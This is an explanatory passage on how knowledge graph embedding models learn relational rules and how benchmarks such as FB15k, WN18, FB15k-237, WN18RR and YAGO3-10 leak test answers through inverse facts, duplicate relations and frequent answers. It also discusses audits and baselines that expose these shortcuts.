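All these experiments use real graphs, where nobody knows exactly which regularities hold. A simple behavioural test is to group the test facts by the properties of their relations. According to *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), most models handle symmetric relations in FB15k-237 easily, while TransE and the convolutional model ConvKB do not. However, high accuracy on a symmetric relation doesn't show that a model used the symmetry, since the reverse of a test fact may not be in the training data. Artificial graphs avoid this problem because their builders choose the rules.

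Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues (2017), in *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning*, generated relations among 50 entities that were symmetric, antisymmetric, transitive, or a combination. True and false facts were equally common, and the models trained on 80% of them. Only ComplEx learned every combination nearly perfectly. TransE did well on the symmetric relation, by shrinking its vector to zero, but struggled with the antisymmetric one. When the models had to learn five relations together from 10% of the facts, even the best were 10 points of average precision below what logical deduction could achieve. (Average precision is 1 if every true fact scores higher than every false one.)

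Their second experiment tested whether a model can apply a learned rule to new people. It used five unconnected families of 23 people each. Four relations (mother, father, son and daughter) are enough to deduce the other 13, such as uncle and grandmother. The training data contained every relation in four families, but only the four basic relations in the fifth. A program that applied the family rules would have scored a perfect 1 on the fifth family's other relations. All the embedding models failed. When the training data also included 10% of the fifth family's other relations, RESCAL reached 0.9.

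A small example shows why the complete families help so little. The model is DistMult with two coordinates, and a fact counts as true if its score is above zero. The vector for "sister" is (−1, −1) and the vector for "grandfather" is (−1, 0). Eva and Lea belong to a complete family, while the training data for Mia and Zoé cover only "sister".

| Pair | Vectors | Score for "sister" | Score for "grandfather" |
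|---|---|---|---|
| Eva and Lea | (1, 2) and (1, −2) | 3 | −1 |
| Mia and Zoé | (2, 1) and (−2, 1) | 3 | 4 |

The model fits every training fact about both pairs, yet it predicts that Mia is Zoé's grandfather. Nothing in training makes the vectors for Mia and Zoé similar to those for Eva and Lea, because the two families share only the relation vectors. Adding other complete families would not change this. Real graphs rarely split into unconnected parts, but Trouillon and colleagues expect a similar weakness when few links connect the parts.

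Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, planted rules in larger graphs. Most of their 37 benchmarks start from FB15k-237 or WN18RR and test one pattern each. To build these, they applied chosen rules to the graph, put most of the resulting facts in the training data and kept the rest for testing. The training data therefore include both the premises and the conclusions of a rule, and the model also has access to the premises of every test fact. The rules needn't make sense, because the aim is to test whether a model can learn a form of rule, whatever its content. A rule might imply, for example, that a person is located in the language they speak.

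The false examples matter as much as the rules. Suppose the rule is that a parent who gave birth to someone is that person's mother. A model could learn the simpler rule that every parent is a mother. It would get all the true test facts right, and random false examples would seldom expose the error, because most of them don't involve a parent and child. Liu and colleagues therefore create false examples by applying the rule with one of its conditions left out, which in this case labels fathers as mothers. All eight systems did significantly worse on these benchmarks than on standard ones. They did much better on symmetry, inversion and one-way implication than on patterns that combine several facts.

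TransE's results on symmetry depended heavily on the graph. On the version of FB15k-237 with 50 symmetric rules, its F1 score was 56.2%, lower than the 66.7% of a baseline that accepted every test fact. (F1 combines the share of accepted facts that are true with the share of true facts accepted.) On the version of WN18RR with five such rules, its F1 score was 98.8%. One possible reason is that a step of zero pulls all linked entities together, which works for a few relations but not for 50. Even on WN18RR, TransE's MRR for entities was 31.3%, less than half that of the best model.

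RotatE did well on a pattern that it provably can't represent, in which one relation implies another but not the reverse. Liu and colleagues suggest that it learned the two relations as equivalent. If so, it answered the test questions correctly with a rule that is too strong, and it would infer "mother" from "parent" as readily as "parent" from "mother", though only the second inference is valid. Conversely, Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues report that some models that provably can infer a pattern do worse in practice than models that can't. Proofs about what a scoring function can represent are therefore a poor guide to what a model learns.

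### Learning a rule from too few examples

The most recent of these studies, by Kim and Kim (2026), in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, argues that many models apply a pattern everywhere after seeing it once. For TransE, the argument takes only a few lines. Let b, l and c be the vectors for "born in", "located in" and "citizen of". If the model fits three facts about Ana exactly, then

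Ana + b = Lyon, Lyon + l = France, Ana + c = France

and therefore b + l = c. This equation no longer contains Ana. For anyone else whose birthplace and its country the model fits exactly, it must predict citizenship of that country, including for Trouillon's man born in Athens who is not Greek. A rule with a confidence of 0.76 has no exact representation in TransE, only a compromise in which some facts fit badly.

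This seems to contradict the family experiment, where the models failed to apply rules to new people. The difference is probably due to the assumption of an exact fit, which TransE can't achieve when a mother has several children. With approximate fits, b + l is only close to c, and the errors can add up. TransE was one of the two models that did best on the fifth family, although it still failed.

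Kim and Kim illustrate the danger with a rule from FB15k-237. Under this rule, if the writer of one film acted in another, the second film is the prequel of the first. This is occasionally true because a few writers appear in their own series, but many more pairs of films meet the condition without being related this way. In PairRE, a model that rescales both entities' vectors, the relation vectors satisfied the equation for this rule nearly as well as they satisfied the equations for common rules.

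Their proposed model, PogRE, represents each relation largely by a full matrix. A single example constrains the matrices in only one direction of the vector space, and a rule becomes universal only after d + 1 independent examples, where d is the length of the entity vectors. They tested the model on two rare rules. For each model, they divided the average distance it gives to the recorded conclusions by the average for the unrecorded ones. A ratio near 1 means the model barely separates the two groups. The ratio was 0.927 for TransE and 0.869 for PogRE.

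The improvement is modest, since PogRE still gives the unrecorded conclusions distances only about 15% larger than those of the recorded ones. Two rules are also too few to support a general claim, and some of the unrecorded conclusions may be true.

### Sound rules and statistical accidents

Kim and Kim call the birthplace rule universal because many examples support it, although it is wrong about many people. They acknowledge that frequency and meaning don't always match. A rule can be sound without being universal, and birth in a country is a real reason to expect citizenship because many countries grant it to their citizens' children, who are often born there. The prequel rule has no comparable reason behind it and holds when a writer happens to act in the right film.

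The number of examples still helps identify rules that hold by accident. FB15k-237 has 237 relations, which allows about 13 million two-step rules even without reversing any relation. With so many candidates, some will be right three times out of three by chance. A confidence of 1.0 from three cases is therefore much weaker evidence than 0.76 from 1,000. Testing a rule on facts not used to find it removes many of these accidental rules, but not those that hold across the whole graph.

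A high confidence also means little if the conclusion is common. In a graph where 80% of people are French, the rule that people who like jazz are French will have a confidence of about 0.8, higher than that of the birthplace rule, even if taste in music is unrelated to nationality. In a less obvious case from Betz and colleagues, the rule that cheese contains whatever nutrients milk contains has a confidence of 0.86. This rule looks sensible because cheese is made from milk, but a rule that replaced milk with salmon might do just as well if most foods in the graph list the same nutrients. Comparing the two rules would show how much of the 0.86 depends on milk.

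The same comparison works on a trained model. An experimenter can change Ana's birthplace to Porto, retrain the model, and check whether it now ranks Portugal above France, then repeat the test for people born in many different countries. A model that follows the majority will still predict France. A model that has learned only that people born in Lyon are French will stop predicting France, but it won't predict Portugal unless it has learned a separate association for Porto. To test for the general rule, the experimenter should choose a new birthplace where no one else in the graph was born, so that the model can infer the town's country only from its location.

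## Audits of benchmarks for shortcuts

Changing Ana's birthplace and retraining the model requires new training runs for every test. Auditing the benchmark for shortcuts takes less computation. The auditor searches the training and test facts for patterns that reveal answers, writes a simple rule that exploits one of these patterns, and compares the rule's accuracy with the model's. If a rule that ignores nearly everything in the graph does as well as a trained model, a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence that the model has learned anything more.

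### Test answers in the training data

Freebase stored many facts twice, once in each direction. When someone recorded that James Ivory directed *A Room with a View*, Freebase also stored the reverse fact, that the film's director was James Ivory. FB15k is a random split of an extract from Freebase, so one fact from such a pair is often in the training data and the other in the test set.

In *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015), Toutanova and Chen counted the test facts whose two entities are also linked by a training fact, in either direction and under any relation. These made up 80.9% of test facts in FB15k and 94.0% in WN18. They then trained a model that uses only these direct links, with a weight for how strongly one relation between two entities suggests another. Its MRR on FB15k was 0.779, compared with 0.555 for their version of DistMult and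 0.320 for TransE.

Two entities can be directly linked by relations that are not reverses of each other. For example, people often work in the city where they live. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) used Freebase's own list of reverse relations and found that 70.3% of FB15k's test facts have their reverse in the training data. In WN18 the share was 93%.

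Dettmers and colleagues tested how far this leakage alone can take a model. Their "inverse model" has no vectors. It treats two relations as inverses if facts of one occur together with reversed facts of the other at a rate of at least

0.99 − (validation share + test share)

The subtraction accounts for pairs whose second half is in the held-out data. On FB15k, the threshold is about 0.81. For each test question, the inverse model looks up reversed facts outside the test set and ranks the matching entities first, in random order. If it finds no match, it gives the correct entity a random rank.

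| Benchmark | Inverse model: MRR | Inverse model: Hits@1 | ConvE: MRR | ConvE: Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| FB15k | 0.660 | 0.658 | 0.657 | 0.558 |
| WN18RR | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.325 | 0.237 |
| YAGO3-10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

On WN18, the inverse model had a higher MRR than every trained model in the comparison. On FB15k, it matched ConvE's MRR, but ConvE placed more correct answers in the top ten (83% against 66%) because the inverse model has to guess when no reverse exists.

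### Building FB15k-237 and WN18RR

Toutanova and Chen built FB15k-237 in response. According to Akrami and colleagues, they started from the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k and kept only one of each pair of near-duplicate or near-inverse relations, which left 237. They also removed every validation and test fact whose two entities appear together in any training fact. This left the inverse model no inverse training facts to predict from, and its MRR fell to 0.010.

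The second step may have removed too much. Akrami and colleagues point out that many people die where they were born, so place of birth and place of death overlap without being redundant. If the training graph contains (Ana, born in, Lyon), FB15k-237 can't include (Ana, works in, Lyon) as a test fact. An entity linked to Ana in training is therefore never the correct answer to a test question about her, and a method could exploit this small new artefact by ranking all such entities lower.

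Dettmers and colleagues built WN18RR from WN18 by keeping one relation from each of seven inverse pairs, which reduced the number of relations from 18 to 11. But three of the remaining relations are symmetric, so a fact can still be in the test data while its reverse is in the training data. Akrami and colleagues found this for 1,052 of the 3,134 test facts, about a third, which explains the inverse model's 0.35. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* notes that another 6.7% of the test facts are impossible to predict sensibly because they involve 212 entities that never occur in the training data.

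The average score on WN18RR therefore combines an easy test with a hard one. Pezeshkpour reports that embedding models reach an MRR above 0.95 on the third of the test set made up of symmetric and nearly symmetric relations. DistMult's overall MRR in the same study is 0.428, so its MRR on the other two thirds is only about 0.17. RotatE's overall MRR is 0.478, which implies about 0.24 on the other two thirds. This also helps explain why deleting single reversed facts reduced performance so much on WN18RR. The targets were facts that the model ranked first, most of which must come from the easy third.

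### The scores before and after

Akrami and colleagues trained the same models on the old and new benchmarks. The table gives each model's MRR, measured with the same code on both versions of each benchmark. The last row is for AMIE, the rule learner.

| Model | FB15k | FB15k-237 | WN18 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.391 | 0.288 | 0.521 | 0.224 |
| DistMult | 0.423 | 0.238 | 0.759 | 0.371 |
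| ComplEx | 0.516 | 0.249 | 0.902 | 0.398 |
| ConvE | 0.698 | 0.305 | 0.945 | 0.429 |
| RotatE | 0.791 | 0.337 | 0.950 | 0.476 |
| AMIE | 0.797 | 0.308 | 0.940 | 0.357 |

These drops don't measure the effect of leakage alone, because the new benchmarks also have less training data and different test questions. A comparison within FB15k is cleaner. ConvE's MRR was 0.734 on test facts with a reverse or duplicate elsewhere in the data and 0.454 on the rest. Since 0.454 is still well above ConvE's 0.305 on FB15k-237, redundancy accounts for only part of the difference between the two benchmarks.

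The newer models lost much of their lead over TransE, and DistMult and ComplEx fell behind it on FB15k-237. Akrami and colleagues suspect that the newer models had improved mainly on redundant questions. They report that of the FB15k test facts that ComplEx ranked first but TransE did not, 95% have a reverse or duplicate in the training data. This is persuasive evidence because the share among all test facts is between 70% and 78%. Some of their other figures are weaker evidence. For ConvE, judged by reciprocal rank, the share is 78%, which may be no higher than in the whole test set.

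Poor tuning probably exaggerated the reversal on FB15k-237. Akrami and colleagues took their training settings from the published code. In the 2026 study, which used 20 seeds per model, ComplEx was again ahead of TransE, at 0.35 against 0.31.

A model that learns inverse relations is making a sound inference, since a film's director has certainly directed the film. Akrami and colleagues object that the situation never arises in practice. Freebase created both facts together, so nobody needs to predict one while the other is already in the graph. This leakage inflates a model's accuracy but does not show that its reasoning is bad, so the remedy is to change the test. Chang, Balažević and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmark and Best Practices for Biomedical Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, found the problem in a graph of clinical terms that lists "is a" and "inverse is a" as separate relations. They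 kept both relations but put each fact and its reverse in the same split, so that training never reveals a test answer this way.

### Duplicate relations and complete grids

Two relations can also duplicate each other in the same direction. Write T₁ and T₂ for the sets of head–tail pairs that they link. Akrami and colleagues call the relations duplicates on FB15k if

|T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₁| > 0.8 and |T₁ ∩ T₂| / |T₂| > 0.8

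One relation in FB15k, for instance, gives a footballer's position over a whole career, and another gives the player's position in a particular team. Few players change position, so the overlaps are 0.87 and 0.97. FB15k has 84 such pairs, and in 80 of them at least one relation is an artefact of removing Freebase's intermediate nodes.

In YAGO3-10, the relations "is affiliated to" and "plays for" make up about 65% of the training facts, and they mostly link the same people to the same clubs. The training data contains duplicates of 2,561 of the 5,000 test facts. RotatE's MRR was 0.612 on these two relations and 0.304 on the others. When Akrami and colleagues removed "plays for" and the redundant symmetric facts, ConvE's MRR fell from 0.542 to 0.204.

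Earlier audits of YAGO3-10 missed this overlap because they used an inverse model, which detects only reversed pairs, and these two relations run in the same direction. Dettmers and colleagues recommended the benchmark after their inverse model failed on it, and *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* cited the same failure as a sign that the benchmark should not suffer from the leakage found in FB15k and WN18. A simple rule that Akrami and colleagues based on overlapping relations reached a Hits@1 of 51.6%, higher than any of the embedding models they tested.

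A different kind of easy question comes from relations that link nearly every possible head to nearly every possible tail. Akrami and colleagues call them Cartesian product relations. If a relation has |H| different heads and |K| different tails, they test whether

number of facts / (|H| × |K|) > 0.8

The relation "climate" links cities to months. Every city has a climate in January, so (Tokyo, climate, January) is true but hardly worth predicting. The useful information in Freebase was the temperature, which FB15k lost along with the intermediate node.

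Of the 1,345 relations in FB15k, 142 are Cartesian product relations. For nine of them, Akrami and colleagues compared TransE with a rule that accepts every combination of a known head and a known tail. The rule had the higher MRR on five, TransE on three, and they tied on one. Cartesian product relations hold only about 2% of the facts in FB15k, so they can't have raised the overall MRR by much. They matter more in analyses of individual relations or rules. Links from foods to nutrients are another example, and they remain in FB15k-237. More than 80% of the possible food-nutrient pairs are present, so a rule that infers the nutrients in cheese from those in salmon should typically have a confidence of about 0.8. Milk therefore contributes little to the 0.86 confidence of the rule about milk and cheese.

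### Frequent answers

Toutanova and Chen also tested a baseline that ignores the entity in the question. For each relation, it learns one weight for each entity as the head and another as the tail. For (Ana, citizen of, ?), Ana's weight is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on each candidate's weight as the tail of "citizen of" and would be the same for Miyuki Sawashiro. In their words, such a model can learn that the "United States is a common nationality".

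On FB15k, this baseline had an MRR of 0.216 and a Hits@10 of 32.4%. That is about two thirds of the MRR they list for TransE and 60% of its Hits@10. A second model, which uses learned vectors to score head and tail separately and adds the results, also ranks answers without using the question's entity. Its MRR was similar, at 0.218. So a model can get a substantial part of its score on FB15k by learning which entities are common answers for each relation.

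A model can score fairly well by always giving the most common answer. Suppose 100 test questions ask for people's citizenship, and 60 of the people are French, 25 Portuguese and 15 Peruvian. One model always ranks France first, so it gets 60 questions right. Another relies on birthplaces and makes mistakes in every group.

| Citizenship | Test questions | Correct: always France | Correct: birthplace model |
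|---|---|---|---|
| French | 60 | 60 | 48 |
| Portuguese | 25 | 0 | 18 |
| Peruvian | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Hits@1 over all questions | 100 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Average of the three groups | – | 0.33 | 0.71 |

A Hits@1 of 0.60 would be excellent on most benchmarks. If the test set had 80 French people, 12 Portuguese and 8 Peruvians, and the success rate in each group stayed the same, the constant answer would score higher, 0.80 to 0.77. Averaging by group exposes the constant answer, but researchers seldom publish such averages. Filtering raises the constant answer's score further. If Inês has French citizenship in the training data and Portuguese citizenship in the test set, the filter removes France from her list, and Portugal, the next most common answer, moves to first place.

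A model that guesses frequent answers does much worse when the head is missing, because no single person is a common answer to (?, citizen of, France). Trained models show a similar imbalance. On the relations in FB15k-237 where many heads share one tail, Akrami and colleagues measured a Hits@10 for RotatE of 87% when the tail was missing and 17% when the head was. DistMult's figures were 76% and 4%. Frequent answers are probably one reason, but a question about a tail also has fewer plausible candidates, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of frequency alone.

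How often entities occur can also change which model scores best. Dettmers and colleagues argue that ConvE handles entities with many incoming links better than DistMult does. The United States, for example, has more than 10,000 incoming "was born in" links. When they deleted such entities from FB15k, DistMult had a higher Hits@10 than ConvE (0.728 against 0.586). They also found a correlation of 0.56 between how central a benchmark's test entities are and how much ConvE reduces DistMult's error. The deletion experiment is better evidence, because with only eight datasets a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in seven.

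Relying on frequency is not always a mistake. If a graph says nothing about Ana except that she is a person, and 60% of its people are French, then France is the best guess. Frequency remains useful when there is other evidence. Suppose 60% of people are French and 2% are Peruvian, and that 1% of French people and 90% of Peruvians were born in Peru. For someone born in Lima, the odds of being Peruvian rather than French are

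(0.02 × 0.90) : (0.60 × 0.01) = 3 : 1

Without the frequencies, the odds would be 90 : 1, which is far too high. A sound model should use both the frequencies and the birthplace. It makes an error if it still ranks France first for this person, or if it keeps using the 60% figure where it no longer holds.

A random split hides the second error because it gives the test set the same frequencies as the training data. The facts actually missing from a graph may have different frequencies. If volunteers recorded the citizenship of French celebrities first, the people whose citizenship is still missing will less often be French, and a model that learned to favor French citizenship will do worse on them than its benchmark score suggests.

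### Harder true-or-false questions

Another weakness of ranking questions as tests for shortcuts is that most of the wrong candidates are absurd. A model that has learned only that people are citizens of countries can rank the right country above thousands of films and football clubs. Pezeshkpour examined this with true-or-false questions, in which a model accepts a fact if its score exceeds a threshold set for that relation. With random false facts, DistMult was right about 95% of the time on both FB15k-237 and YAGO3-10. With high-scoring false facts whose new entity was of the wrong type, accuracy fell to 48% and 46%. Some fall was inevitable because these false facts were chosen for their high scores. It is still surprising that entities of the wrong type scored so highly, because a model that had learned what kind of thing each relation links should have rejected them.

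Two simple baselines tested the ranking scores. One ranks only entities linked to the question's entity by an inverse or duplicate relation and orders them by popularity. The other adds up learned weights for short paths between the head and tail entities. The table gives MRR.

| Model | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.295 | 0.428 | 0.409 |
| RotatE | 0.331 | 0.478 | 0.471 |
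| Inverse or duplicate relations | – | 0.338 | 0.286 |
| Short paths | 0.181 | 0.364 | 0.322 |

Pezeshkpour describes the path baseline as comparable to the embedding models. That is fair for WN18RR, where it uses about 2,000 parameters compared with DistMult's 8.1 million, but on FB15k-237 it reaches little more than half of RotatE's MRR. A short path is also not necessarily a shortcut, since the path from Ana through Lyon to France is evidence that a good model should use.

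Pezeshkpour built a new test called YAGO3-TC to get false facts that are both plausible and reliably labelled. It starts from 1,000 random test facts of YAGO3-10, without the duplicate relation "is affiliated to". Replacing the head or tail of each fact with the ten that RotatE and TuckER each scored highest gave 28,364 different facts. Some were clearly false, either because the relation allows only one answer or because the entity had the wrong type. Crowd workers checked the rest against Wikipedia and Google. Three workers checked each fact, and it counted as true if at least two accepted it. If only one did, two more workers had to confirm it. As a quality check, 100 known facts went through the same process, and 96 were labelled true. Of the 28,364 facts, 2,976 (10.5%) were labelled true.

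The table shows results with thresholds that Pezeshkpour set using random false facts. The type check accepts a fact if its head and tail each suit the relation, even if they have no connection to each other. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random true fact scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
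| DistMult | 29.4% | 11.6% | 86.6% | 20.4% | 0.61 |
| RotatE | 27.0% | 10.9% | 83.7% | 19.4% | 0.58 |
| TuckER | 63.3% | 14.4% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 0.64 |
| Type check | 32.2% | 11.8% | 84.8% | 20.8% | 0.61 |
| Short paths | 61.0% | 12.2% | 43.8% | 19.0% | 0.60 |

Accuracy is misleading because a model that rejected every fact would be right 89.5% of the time. F1 is more informative, but accepting every fact gives an F1 of 19.0%, and no model does much better. Setting the thresholds on harder validation questions raised RotatE's accuracy to 88.6% and its precision to 42.1%, but its recall fell to 12.8% and its F1 hardly changed.

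The most worrying result is that the type check scores close to the trained models. For citizenship, it accepts any person with any country, yet it separates true from false facts about as well as DistMult does. However, RotatE or TuckER had ranked every question in the test near the top. It is hard for any model to tell true from false within such a narrow range of scores, so an AUC of 0.6 understates how well these models separate ordinary candidates. The selection can't fully explain DistMult's poor result, because DistMult wasn't used to choose the questions.

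The results also vary a lot between relations. TuckER's precision was 79% for a person's gender, which has very few possible answers, but only 2% for birthplace.

### Unseen entities and pretrained models

The embedding models in these audits can only rank entities that occurred in training. "Inductive" models can also make predictions about new entities, because they learn patterns of links instead of one vector per entity. Researchers test them on graphs whose entities did not appear in the training graph, so the models can't rely on having memorised that France is a common answer, but they could still use other shortcuts.

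*Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) reports that Personalized PageRank performs competitively with trained models on most inductive datasets. This method ranks entities by the share of time a random walker would spend at each. The walker starts at the question's entity, follows random links, and jumps back to the start with a fixed probability at each step. In a graph consisting only of the chain Ana – Lyon – France – Nice, a walker who starts at Ana and jumps back with probability 0.5 at each step spends 31% of the time at Lyon, 9% at France and 2% at Nice.

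Personalized PageRank ignores the names of the relations, so it gives the same list for Ana's citizenship, her employer and her favourite music. It can do well only if correct answers tend to be close to the question's entity and most wrong ones are farther away. The 2024 paper traces this pattern to the way researchers sample inductive datasets from ordinary benchmarks. Most methods did worse on datasets built by a new procedure. This suggests that the old scores depended partly on distance, although the new datasets may also be harder for other reasons.

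FB15k contains only Freebase entities that also appear in Wikipedia, so a language model pretrained on web text may have been trained on sentences that state many of the benchmark's test facts. No split of the graph can solve this problem. Toutanova and Chen found in 2015 that text mentioning two entities together helps to predict relations between them. They deliberately added such text to the graph, but users of a pretrained model may not know which sentences were in its training data.

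One check is to ask the language model the test questions without showing it the graph. Correct answers would mean it didn't need the graph, but not that it had memorised the facts, since a model might guess Sawashiro's nationality from her name. Replacing all names with invented ones prevents both recall and guessing, but also removes legitimate knowledge, such as that Lyon is in France. Testing on facts that became true only after the model's training data was collected prevents recall without removing that knowledge. These facts are unlikely to be representative of the graph, though, because only some relations change often enough to supply them.

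### Availability and use

Audits can establish that a shortcut is available and that a model is more accurate where it applies. These findings don't establish that the model used the shortcut for a particular answer, because sound evidence may point to the same answer, as Ana's birthplace does.

Differences in performance between groups of questions may also have causes other than shortcuts. ConvE did much better on the redundant facts in FB15k, but these facts may involve more common relations, which are easier to learn. An auditor could compare redundant and non-redundant facts that have the same relation and equally frequent entities. If the gap persisted, it would be stronger evidence that the model relies on redundancy, though still only a correlation.

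On WN18, every model had access to the inverse of most test facts, and DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE all scored well. But when Bhardwaj and colleagues added false facts, they found that only ComplEx depended mainly on inversion. Nobody could have predicted this from the accuracy figures.

An audit supports a firmer conclusion when it finds that a shortcut is absent than when it finds one present. No test fact in FB15k-237 has its reverse in the training data, so ConvE's MRR of about 0.3 there can't come from looking up reversed facts. It may still come from predicting frequent answers, which were not filtered out of FB15k-237.
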